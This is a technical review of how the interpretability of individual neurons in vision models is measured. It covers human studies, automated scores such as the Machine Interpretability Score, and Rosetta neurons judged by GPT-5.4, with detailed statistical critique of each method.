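Zimmermann and colleagues gave the same kind of test to crowd workers for nine models. Seven are convolutional: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, ResNet-50 and three variants of ResNet-50. The variants are a wider network, a network trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input, and a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images. The other two models are transformers, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B. The researchers drew 84 units per model, picking a layer first and then a unit within it. In the transformers, they drew only from the feed-forward layers.

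The researchers chose 84 units per model after a pilot study in which the first authors and other members of their laboratory answered trials for GoogLeNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The two models differed by 10 percentage points. The researchers decided that a difference of this size would matter in practice and calculated that they needed 86 units per model to detect it with 95% power at a significance level of 0.01. They also wanted 30 answers per unit and 40 trials per participant, and they settled on 84 units because that number required exactly 63 participants. They therefore chose the sample size to compare models, not to identify which units within a model are easy.

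For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the ImageNet training images, reserved the top 180 as possible examples and took the query images from the next 20. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking. They released all the responses, more than 130,000 on 767 units, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. About 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

Every model scored about 80% with photographs as examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores as 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B. Most differences between models were not significant, though ViT-B and ConvNeXt both scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test the transformers with synthetic images, because they found no sound way to make them. The one published method for transformers adds large-scale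 noise, and without the noise the images were unintelligible.

A typical feed-forward unit in ViT-B is quite meaningful to people, at least when they only have to distinguish the images that activate it most from those that activate it least.

In CLIP ViT-B, units in later layers were easier to understand than units in earlier ones, and the correlation between a layer's position and its average interpretability score was strong and highly significant. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 showed the same trend, but the correlations were much smaller for ViT-B and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so.

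Because they averaged the scores within each layer first, this correlation overstates how well the layer predicts the score of a single unit. Suppose that layer and score have a correlation of 0.3 across individual units, so that the layer explains 9% of the variance. If CLIP ViT-B has 12 layers with seven sampled units each, averaging divides the remaining 91% by seven, and the correlation rises to

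$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.91/7}} \approx 0.64 .$$

Even so, a random control set for this model needs to come from the same layers as the selected set.

### Harder query images

The query images in the main experiment were extreme. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so an image ranked between 181 and 200 is in the top 0.016%. To test whether people understand a unit's behaviour more generally, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme query images and the same kind of extreme examples. The table shows how much less extreme the query images were in each version. The last column gives the distance between the two query images in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed activations.

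| Version | High query image | Images that activate the unit more | Distance between query images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Rank 181 to 200 | About 190 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 | 2.1 |

Scores fell sharply when the query images moved to the 99th percentile, and they kept falling after that. With synthetic examples, people scored close to chance even in the medium version. A unit's score in the easy version was a poor predictor of how far that score would fall, so units that were easy to understand at their most extreme activations were not necessarily easy to understand at less extreme ones.

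The step from easy to medium is very large in rank, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as small. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images in each of its 1,000 classes. For a neuron that responds only to zebras, all the zebra photographs fit into the first 1,280 places of the ranking, so an image at rank 12,800 probably contains no zebra. People who understood this neuron perfectly would still have to guess which of two zebra-free images activates it more. The harder versions therefore put neurons for rare features at a disadvantage, and rules based on high kurtosis or low firing frequency tend to select these neurons. A neuron for a common texture, such as grass, would not have this disadvantage.

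The researchers reasoned that the harder versions would be unfair if the most extreme activations formed a separate peak, since the examples and the query images might then reflect different behaviours. The distributions they plotted, for 15 units of GoogLeNet, had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But GoogLeNet was not one of the models in the harder experiment, and a feature that occurs in one image in a thousand might be too rare to produce a visible second peak.

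They ran the harder versions only on ResNet-50 and its CLIP variant. For transformers, the score of about 80% measures how well people distinguish extreme images, and the experiment gives no estimate for more ordinary ones.

### Do activation patterns predict the scores?

Although the nine models had similar averages, the units within each model varied widely. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two possible explanations based on the units' activations.

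The first idea was that a unit is easier to understand if its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, where people can see what causes it. Concentration was measured as the average local contrast of each unit's activation map over the ImageNet validation images, and only for the seven convolutional networks. The rank correlations between contrast and score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14.

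The second idea was that rarely active units respond to something specific, which people should find easier to recognise. The share of non-positive values in a unit's map, calculated for all nine models including the transformers, was only weakly related to the score, and the relation was not significant. The share of images on which the whole map was non-positive was not strongly related to the score either.

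These are the most direct human results on whether an activation statistic can identify understandable units, but 84 units per model are few for this purpose. With Fisher's transformation, the standard error of a correlation $r$ from $n$ units is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ on the scale of $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which is 1/9 for 84 units. To detect a true correlation $\rho$ with 80% power at the usual 5% level, a study needs

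$$\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \ge \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{9} = 0.311, \qquad \text{so } \rho \ge 0.30 .$$

A true correlation of 0.2 would be significant in only about 45% of such samples, and a correlation of 0.1 in about 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, selecting the top tenth of neurons would raise the average score by about 5 points according to the formula for the selection gap, which is more than the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B. In any single model, the study could therefore easily have missed a relation that would be useful for choosing neurons.

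Together, the results from the seven convolutional networks rule out a shared correlation between contrast and score of even moderate strength, although no single result could do so. If the true correlation were 0.2 in every network, each measured correlation would have a probability of about 0.29 of being 0.14 or lower. The probability that all seven would be that low is $0.29^7$, which is less than one in a thousand. A shared correlation of −0.2 is also implausible, because a measured value as high as 0.14 would then be very unlikely. The results do not rule out a relation that exists in only some of the networks.

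The descriptions "weak" and "non-significant" are too vague for a comparable calculation for sparseness, but the released dataset would allow one. If a correlation were the same in all nine models, combining them would give 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.10. With only the two transformers, the correlation would have to be about 0.22 for the same power.

The sparseness measures may also capture the idea behind them poorly. Both ignore how strong a positive activation is, and the whole-map measure also depends on the size of the map. If a unit has a 95% chance of being non-positive at each position, independently of the others, a whole 7 × 7 map would be non-positive for $0.95^{49}$, or 8%, of images, while a whole 14 × 14 map would almost never be. Maps in convolutional networks usually shrink from layer to layer, so the whole-map measure partly reflects depth. A ViT doesn't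 have this problem because every layer has the same number of patches.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not test class selectivity or the mean, maximum, variance or kurtosis of activations across images. Their results count against the intuition that rarely active units must be clearer, but they do not show whether ranking units by any of these other statistics would identify clearer ones.

### Later experiments

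Colin and colleagues tested whether participants could succeed without knowing what activates a unit. They repeated the forced-choice task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the nine high-activation examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking. These images carry little information about the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance. Participants could still see the low-activation examples and use them to eliminate one of the query images, as some in the GoogLeNet experiment had reported doing.

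Colin and colleagues argue that each model's score should be compared with its own baseline. ViT-B/32 is then about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23, which reverses their order. The difference between the baselines is well supported, at about four times its standard error, but the reversal is much less certain. Each original score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the sampling of units alone, and the baselines add their own error, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Subtracting the baseline also assumes that people rely on elimination just as much when the high-activation examples are informative.

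Neither study explains why the baseline was lower for the transformer, but the nonlinearity may contribute. The output of GELU can't fall below about −0.17. If the ranking used activations after GELU, the lowest-ranked images would differ little in activation and might have nothing in common. Some of the convolutional units are measured before the ReLU, where activations can be strongly negative, so their lowest-ranked images may share a clear theme. Neurons in the same model could differ in a similar way. If a selection rule favoured neurons whose low-activation images are easy to recognise, the selected set would score higher even if people understood its neurons no better.

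Colin and colleagues revisited the idea that concentrated activations are easier to understand. They measured how well people understand features of six vision transformers by asking participants either to click where a feature would be active in a new image or to describe the feature in words. They rated locality from 0, for a feature active evenly across the image, to 1, for a feature active at a single pixel. Models with more local features had higher scores for human understanding, with a correlation of 0.91 for the clicking task.

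This correlation does not contradict the earlier result on contrast, because it compares six model averages, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units within convolutional networks. More local models could be easier to understand for some other reason, so choosing the most local neurons within one model might not help. The features also came from sparse autoencoders, not neurons, and the researchers had selected them for their importance to the model's predictions.

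In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues used 80 neurons from DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, to test whether a fixed budget is better spent on more neurons or on more answers per neuron. When they repeatedly drew 30 of the 80 neurons, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.014. When they kept all 80 but used only three answers to a single image for each, it was 0.028. They concluded that adding neurons is the better use of the budget. With draws of 60 neurons, the standard deviation fell to 0.006, but this understates the variation to expect when sampling from the whole model, because any two draws of 60 from the same 80 share most of their neurons. Their results for smaller subsets imply a standard deviation of about 0.10 between neurons, so 60 neurons drawn from the full model would give a standard error of about 0.013.

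A human study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a different test, in which the two query images were copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered. Participants found a ViT significantly harder to understand than two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The study tested units from the output layer, where each unit represents a class, so the result does not apply to neurons in the feed-forward layers.

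Human experiments can cover only a tiny share of a model's neurons. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaced human participants with an automated measure and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models.

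## Automated scores for every neuron in a network

An experiment with 84 neurons per model estimates the average score well but is too small to test most selection rules. Automated scoring takes so few resources per neuron that researchers can score every neuron in a network. They can then compute the population mean and spread exactly and test any selection rule afterwards, by marking the neurons the rule would have picked and calculating the selection gap, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)/E[w]$, from the stored scores. Even the top 1% of neurons in ViT-B/16 contains about 369 neurons. The calculation that gave a smallest detectable correlation of 0.30 for 84 neurons gives 0.015 for all 36,864.

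Scoring every neuron removes the sampling error, but an automated score can still differ from human understanding. An activation statistic might even be related only to the part of the score that has nothing to do with people. If the statistic has a correlation of $r_1$ with the automated score, and the automated score has a correlation of $r_2$ with human scores, the correlation between the statistic and the human scores can be anywhere in the range

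$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} .$$

If a statistic has a correlation of $r_1 = 0.2$ with an automated score, and the score has a correlation of $r_2 = 0.8$ with human judgments, the correlation between the statistic and human judgments can be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.75. An automated score therefore has to agree very closely with human judgments before researchers can use it to tell whether a statistic weakly correlated with it finds understandable neurons.

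### The Machine Interpretability Score

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants in the forced-choice test with a formula. In each task, $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the high- and low-activation examples, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the two query images. A program called DreamSim measures how similar two images are. It compares their representations in several vision networks that its developers had fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a query image and a set of examples. The formula first computes

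$$D = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

and then converts $D$ into a probability of answering correctly, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha D})$. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks, which together use the 200 highest-ranked and 200 lowest-ranked ImageNet training images.

The constant $\alpha$ is the only free parameter, and the researchers fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units in the earlier dataset. They report a value of 0.16. The formula multiplies $D$ by $\alpha$, but they presumably divided $D$ by 0.16 instead. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so $D$ is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66, whereas the reported scores reach 0.99. With division, a $D$ of 0.22 gives a score of 0.80.

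The formula can give a high score by elimination, which is also how some human participants succeed. Suppose the low query image has an average similarity of 0.52 to the low examples, and the other three average similarities are 0.30. $D$ is then 0.22 and the score is 0.80, although the high-activation images have nothing special in common.

Across the units that people had already scored, the MIS correlated with the human scores at 0.80. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82, because each human score comes from about 30 answers. If that ceiling is right, the correlation with noise-free human scores would be about 0.98, and the range in the example above would shrink to between −0.02 and 0.41. But most of these units come from convolutional networks, and the agreement could be weaker for transformers.

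The correlation was 0.98 for the averages of whole models. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with an older similarity measure, LPIPS, the correlation stayed at 0.98 for model averages but fell to about 0.5 for single units. A score can thus rank models almost perfectly and still be poor at ranking neurons, and a test of a selection rule requires ranking neurons.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used the MIS to select units. They took the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring previously untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and ran the human experiment on them with 236 participants. People understood the high-scoring units significantly better than the randomly drawn units from the earlier dataset, and understood the random units significantly better than the low-scoring ones. The human scores were close to the predicted averages of 0.99 for the high group and about 0.6 for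 the low group.

This is good evidence that the MIS can find understandable units in convolutional networks. The participants were new, so noise in their answers could not have influenced the selection. But the images came from the same collection that was used to compute the MIS, so the experiment doesn't show how the selected units would score on new images. The MIS uses activations only to rank the images and then measures what those images look like, so it is not an activation statistic.

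### Seventy million units

Scoring all 835 models, each trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, took roughly 1,000 GPU hours. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest.

The best units scored about 0.95 in every model, and most of the difference between models came from their worst units. In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two peaks, and the lower one was only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. The mean alone would hide these low-scoring units, as would a gallery of the most understandable ones. For example, if a fifth of a model's units score 0.55 and the rest 0.90, the mean is 0.83, which looks unremarkable.

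Vision transformers tended to score low. Among the nine models that people had tested, CLIP ViT-B/32 had the lowest average MIS, followed by the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and then ViT-B/32. These three still scored lowest when the query images came from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of activation instead of the extremes. Other transformers scored higher, with EVA-02 Small averaging 0.890 and a ViT-B with 8-pixel patches averaging 0.871, compared with 0.908 for GoogLeNet.

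*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* also reports that ViTs usually score lower on its automated measures. The two sources agree less well about accuracy, so rankings of models clearly depend on the score used. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower MIS, with a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower in SemanticLens.

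The units scored in the vision transformers are not exactly the neurons defined at the start. The paper reports analysing only "the linear layers in each attention head", but its example units include an output of a feed-forward network's second matrix in CLIP ViT-B/32 and an output of a normalisation layer in ViT-B/32. Neither is a coordinate of the hidden layer after the nonlinearity, so the low averages are only indirect evidence about feed-forward neurons.

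The researchers excluded units as constant if their highest and lowest activations over the whole ImageNet training set differed by less than $10^{-8}$. Of the 835 models, 256 had no constant units, 89 had more than 1% and 22 had more than 5%. Excluding these units raises a model's average score. If 5% of a model's units are constant and the others average 0.85, counting the constant ones at chance level would lower the mean to 0.83, which is noticeable when all 835 averages lie within 11 points of each other.

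The threshold is also very low. If a GELU neuron's inputs always stay between −6 and −5, its activations are never further from zero than 0.0000015, yet they vary by about 140 times the threshold. The neuron would count as live, and its top-activating images would depend on activation differences far too small to matter to the network.

Scores also varied with a layer's depth in the network. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85 when the researchers averaged the layers into 30 groups, but only 0.38 across individual layers. The correlation between relative width and score fell from 0.94 to 0.26. The averaging makes depth and width look like much better predictors of how understandable a layer's units are than they really are.

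There is still no test of whether any activation statistic predicts the MIS of single units. The closest result comes from sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of ResNet-50, where the average MIS rose from 0.892 to 0.918 as the number of active features fell from 233 to 35. Such a test would take little extra compute, because the pass through the dataset that ranks the images also provides everything needed to calculate a neuron's mean, variance, firing frequency and kurtosis.

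Such a test would have to account for how the MIS is built. The score depends only on the ranking of images, so rescaling a neuron's activations cannot change it, but very rare firing can lower it. If a neuron responds to a feature that occurs in only 50 of the 1.28 million training images, the other 150 of its top 200 images do not contain the feature. The high query images come from the end of that list, so an interpretable neuron may score close to chance.

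### Image similarity weighted by activation

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that uses all images instead of the extremes. They first rescale a neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ the similarity between images $n$ and $m$, the monosemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by activation:

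$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

The similarities come from DINOv2. The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs rather than by their total weight. Under that formula, a neuron active on 1% of the images could not score above 0.0001, yet some reported scores are 1.00. The paper also describes the score as a weighted average, which fits the results much better.

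A small example shows how this score depends on firing frequency. Take two photographs of cats and two of cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each kind and 0.2 between kinds, and let each image have a weight of either 0 or 1. A neuron that fires equally on all four images scores the average of all six pairs:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.2}{6} \approx 0.43 .$$

A neuron that fires on only two images scores 0.9 if the images are of the same kind and 0.2 if they are not. Two random images have a one-third chance of being of the same kind, so the expected score is again 0.43. Sparse firing therefore widens the spread of the scores without raising their mean. The best of many sparse neurons, or any set that a researcher selects for high scores, will score well by luck alone.

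Pach and colleagues compared the original neurons of a CLIP ViT-L with features from sparse autoencoders. The original neurons here are coordinates of the class token between blocks, or of the final output, rather than feed-forward neurons. The table gives the scores for the final output with one of their two autoencoder designs. Each autoencoder keeps about 20 features active per image.

| What they scored | Average | Lowest | Highest |
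|---|---|---|---|
| 768 original coordinates | 0.0135 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, 768 features | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Autoencoder, 3,072 features | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder, 12,288 features | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.91 |
| Autoencoder, 49,152 features | 0.13 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The paper emphasises the highest scores, but these are weak evidence because the lowest scores also get lower as the autoencoders grow. A score of 1.00 requires all images with any weight to have identical DINOv2 embeddings, which is easiest for a feature that fires on only two near-duplicates. The average is better evidence because random sparse firing would leave it at its baseline. Its rise from 0.0135 to 0.23 therefore indicates that the features fire on similar images.

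The score could hardly detect a clear theme in a neuron, so the original neurons may still have one. Suppose a neuron's activations over 50,000 images are normally distributed. The lowest and highest will be about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so after rescaling the average image has a weight of 0.5 and the top 1% have an average weight of 0.82. Pairs within the top 1% then make up only $(0.01 \times 0.82/0.5)^2$, or 0.027%, of the total weight. Even if those 500 images all showed zebras, with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, the score would rise by just 0.0002. The score of 0.0135 is probably little more than the average similarity of two arbitrary photographs. When the researchers measured similarity with a CLIP model instead, the original neurons averaged 0.48 and the features at most 0.62.

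Feed-forward neurons would have a related problem, because GELU can output negative values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on 1% of the images, all of them zebras, and almost zero on the rest, except for one image where it is −0.17. The rescaling turns zero into 0.17/8.17, or about 0.02. So many images have near-zero activations that together they get two thirds of the total weight, and the score is only about 0.1. A ReLU neuron with the same response to zebras would score 0.9.

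In a study that selected rarely firing neurons and used this score, those neurons could therefore score much higher than random ones even if the top-activating images of both sets were equally coherent. To separate the effect of firing frequency from that of coherence, the study would need random neurons matched for firing frequency, or a score computed from the same number of images for every neuron.

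Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgments. They showed crowd workers the 16 top-activating images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused. They drew neurons at random from the final layer of CLIP ViT-L and from three autoencoders, but balanced the pairs so that small and large differences in score were about equally common. The majority of three workers agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 pairs. Agreement was above 90% for the largest differences but only 56% for differences below 0.1.

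Since the original neurons have almost identical scores, every pair of them belongs to the group with 56% agreement. That group had 126 pairs, so 56% is within about 1.3 standard errors of guessing. The study supports using the score to compare features whose scores differ widely, but not to rank the original neurons. The researchers planned to release the workers' choices and each neuron's activations on 50,000 images, which would let others test directly whether kurtosis or firing frequency predicts what people choose.

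### Checking descriptions across the whole activation range

A neuron's top-activating images may represent only a small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on accuracy and loss for every image. On average, the top 0.03% of images accounted for 0.26% of a channel's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A score based only on its top images could rate this channel as perfectly clear and miss its response to the animals.

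Their alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. An image-text model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in held-out images, and the score is the correlation between the resulting predictions and the real activations. This covers the whole range of activations, but the score again depends on their distribution. If a neuron's top 0.1% of images are exactly the zebras, its correlation with "zebra" can't exceed 0.11 if its activations are normally distributed, but is 1 if it fires equally on all zebras and not on other images. Rarely firing neurons therefore have an advantage when each description is a single rare concept.

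Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, adapted this correlation for human raters, who judge whether a concept is present in an image. Rating every image three times would cost about 600 dollars per description. To reduce the cost, they mostly sampled images that activate the neuron unusually strongly or weakly and that a model predicts will be informative about the concept, then reweighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth of the ratings.

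Rater errors were the other problem. In a test on five neurons of ResNet-50, individual answers were wrong 13% of the time. For a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. The measured correlation would be about 0.07 even for a neuron that matched the concept perfectly. The researchers therefore combined answers with Bayes' rule. If a concept has a prior probability of 1%, one positive answer raises that probability to 6% and three raise it to 75%. Together, the two methods reduced the projected cost of their main comparison of explanation methods from $108,000 to $720.

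The researchers had picked the five neurons because their concepts were clear, such as lizards. The 13% error rate may therefore be too low for descriptions of typical neurons, and a correction based on it would trust the raters too much. An earlier study, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), represents typical neurons better because it drew up to 200 neurons at random from each of five layers in two convolutional networks. However, its raters compared each description with only the ten top-activating images.

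Checks from 2026 have mostly used random samples of learned features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models rate images that three methods generated to illustrate 100 random features of a vision model. The raters did not know which method had made each image, and the same method scored highest with the people and with both models. This is agreement about averages, so, as with the similarity measures behind the MIS, it does not show that people and models agree about individual features.

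Features can also be filtered before a random sample is drawn. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which studies language models, used GPT-4o to score 100 features per method and validated the model's annotations against human annotators. It drew the features uniformly at random from those that had passed filters for activation strength and for the number of texts in which they were active. The average score therefore describes only features that pass these filters, and without scores for the rejected features, we cannot tell whether the filters raised or lowered it.

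## Neurons selected by shared activation patterns compared with random ones

Dravid and colleagues compared Rosetta neurons, each of which has a counterpart in an independently trained model, with a random control set from the same vision transformers. GPT-5.4 judged both sets and classified a larger share of the Rosetta neurons as monosemantic, and the difference grew with model size. The comparison is unusually direct, but the two sets may also differ in ways other than whether their neurons have counterparts.

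### How a neuron qualifies

To compare two models, Dravid and colleagues run both on the same images, discard the class token and interpolate the patch activations to a common grid. For a neuron $u$ in one model and a neuron $v$ in the other, they compute the Pearson correlation over all patch positions in all images:

$$r_{uv}=\frac{\overline{a_u a_v}-\bar a_u\,\bar a_v}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v} .$$

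Here $a_u$ and $a_v$ are the two neurons' activations at the same position, a bar marks an average over all positions, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the activations' standard deviations. The two neurons match if they are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning $v$ has the highest correlation with $u$ of all neurons in $v$'s model, and $u$ has the highest correlation with $v$ of all neurons in $u$'s model.

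Selecting neurons whose activation patterns correlate across two models is very different from ranking neurons by the size or frequency of their activations. Activations of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 at four positions correlate perfectly with activations of 0, 0, 10 and 30, so a neuron can qualify however weak its activations are. It can fire on half of all patches or on one in a thousand, as long as a neuron in the other model fires on the same ones.

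The rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could arise by chance. If the similarities between two groups of $N$ neurons were independent and random, about $N/2$ pairs would be mutual nearest neighbours, because the highest value in a row has a roughly even chance of also being the highest in its column. Two checks suggest that chance matches are much rarer in practice. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not increase steadily with model size. In trained networks, the researchers shuffled the patch positions of one model before computing the correlations, which preserves each neuron's distribution of activations but destroys the link between the two models' responses. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

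The judge scored five separate groups of 100 Rosetta neurons per model, so each model must have at least 500. Chance matches should therefore make up at most about a fifth of the set. If these matches resemble random neurons, they make the difference between Rosetta and random neurons look smaller than it is.

Dravid and colleagues also explain why shared neurons should be easier to understand. Suppose that a neuron's activation consists of one feature with variance 1 and interference from other features with variance $1/s$. If a neuron in a second model responds to the same feature with the same $s$, and the interference in the two models is independent, their correlation is

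$$\frac{1}{1+1/s}=\frac{s}{1+s} .$$

The correlation is 0.9 for $s = 9$ and 0.2 for $s = 0.25$, so neurons dominated by a single feature are the most likely to match.

The argument depends on the two models mixing features independently. The researchers reproduced its predictions in a simulation, but they had designed the simulated networks to mix features independently. If two real models both combine snow with sled dogs because they often appear in the same photographs, the neurons could match even though each responds to two features. Neurons that are active along the image border could also match, and their top-activating images might have nothing else in common.

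### What GPT-5.4 judged

In these experiments, each pair consists of a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, and an ordinary vision transformer. The diffusion model generates 50,000 images, 50 for each ImageNet class. For each neuron, GPT-5.4 gives its yes-or-no verdict on the 20 generated images that activate the neuron most and adds a short description.

The prompt does not include which set a neuron belongs to. Under its instructions, a single pattern counts even if it is hard to name, which probably raises the rate of yes answers in both sets. With 500 neurons per set, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is at most 3.2 percentage points.

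The researchers tested OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP models, at sizes from ViT-B/16 to 4.4 billion parameters. As size increased, the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. They found the same pattern in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models matched with it. They plot these rates but do not tabulate them. Rosetta neurons had similar rates in DINOv2 and the diffusion models, but this is only partly independent evidence because the neurons come from the same matched pairs. The rates for the other neurons differed between the two families.

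Dravid and colleagues also repeated the test, giving GPT-5.4 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 images per neuron. The rates fell in both sets of neurons as the number of images increased, and the estimates began to stabilise at around 20 images. This fall is expected, since a second feature can easily be absent from a small number of images. If a tenth of a neuron's strongest images show a second feature, the chance that none of them is included is 81% with two images, 12% with 20 and 0.5% with 50.

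The gap between Rosetta neurons and the others stayed about the same regardless of the number of images, so it does not depend on a handful of the strongest activations. But even 50 images are only the top 0.1% of the collection, which means the verdicts apply only to extreme activations.

In a test of the judge on random neurons from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate each neuron. Its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, it found about 3.5 of the five activating images and wrongly chose about 0.5 of the other five. Many random neurons in this model must therefore have a theme that GPT-5.4 can recognise in new images.

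This test is evidence that GPT-5.4 can recognise what activates a neuron, but it does not validate the yes-or-no verdicts. The neuron for dogs and car wheels, for example, could be fully predictable and still be polysemantic. The test used only random neurons, so it does not show whether Rosetta neurons are more predictable. The paper does not report how the verdicts compare with human judgements.

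Errors in the verdicts would shrink the measured gap if the error rates were the same in both sets. Suppose GPT-5.4 correctly identifies 90% of monosemantic neurons and 80% of polysemantic ones. A true gap of 40 percentage points would then appear as $40 \times (0.9 + 0.8 - 1) = 28$ points. But the errors could also favour one set. For instance, if GPT-5.4 recognises objects more reliably than textures, the set with more object neurons will get a higher measured rate.

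### Were the two sets comparable?

The main text describes the control groups as "matched", but the appendix describes a random draw of 100 non-Rosetta neurons from the model for each group. The groups are the same size, and GPT-5.4 judged them using the same kind of material. The described procedure does not match them by layer, firing frequency or any other activation statistic.

In a vision transformer, a random draw spreads the control neurons evenly over the layers, while Rosetta neurons are distributed unevenly and, in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, are concentrated in early layers. Suppose that 60% of the Rosetta neurons but only 25% of the control neurons come from the first quarter of the network. If GPT-5.4 judged 60% of neurons in those layers monosemantic and 40% in later layers, the difference in layers alone would produce a gap of $0.35 \times 20 = 7$ percentage points between the two groups.

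The imbalance could also make the gap look smaller than it is. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understood later layers of CLIP ViT-B better than early ones. If GPT-5.4's verdicts followed the same pattern, a concentration in early layers would lower the rate for Rosetta neurons. Dravid and colleagues found no depth profile common to all model sizes, so a single layer effect is unlikely to explain the whole trend, though there could still be one in any given model.

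The researchers did draw controls from the same layers for a small display of top-activating images in ViT-L/14. The Rosetta neurons looked more coherent than the controls there too, but the researchers say the sample is too small to be evidence on its own.

Activation statistics could also differ between the sets. Dead neurons, whose activations hardly vary, are unlikely to have stable counterparts, so most should end up in the control population. Their top images depend on tiny differences in activation and will rarely share a theme. If a tenth of the control neurons were dead and never received a yes, a 40% yes rate among the live ones would fall to 36% overall. Part of the gap between the sets would then reflect the difference between live and dead neurons, which a simple variance threshold could also detect.

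The shuffling check does not address this problem. It shows that similar distributions of activations are not enough to produce many matches, but neurons that do match may still have unusual distributions. Separating the two explanations would require control neurons whose activation statistics are similar to those of the Rosetta neurons.

The same images may also have been used both to select neurons and to judge them. Dravid and colleagues do not describe a separate set of images for judging, and for the diffusion models they reuse activations stored during image generation. A match shows that a neuron in a second model responds similarly, but only on the same images. As with the duplicate zebra photographs, several nearly identical generated pictures could both raise the correlation between two neurons and make their top images appear to share a theme.

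When the researchers varied the number of generated images, the set of Rosetta neurons became stable by 50,000, so random error in the correlations probably has little influence on the selection. A bias shared by all images from one generator could still affect it.

The other check compared real and generated images for a different pair of models, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. Generated images gave about 93% as many matches as real ones, and about 80% of all the matches found with either kind of image were found with both, so generated images recovered about 86% of the matches found with real images. The selection therefore carries over fairly well to photographs, but the check did not repeat GPT-5.4's verdicts on them.

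For language models, the researchers' measure of selectivity avoids the overlap because it depends only on the model's weights. In the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, selectivity increased with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. Shared text examples can't explain that difference, but selectivity here measures what a neuron promotes in the output, not what activates it.

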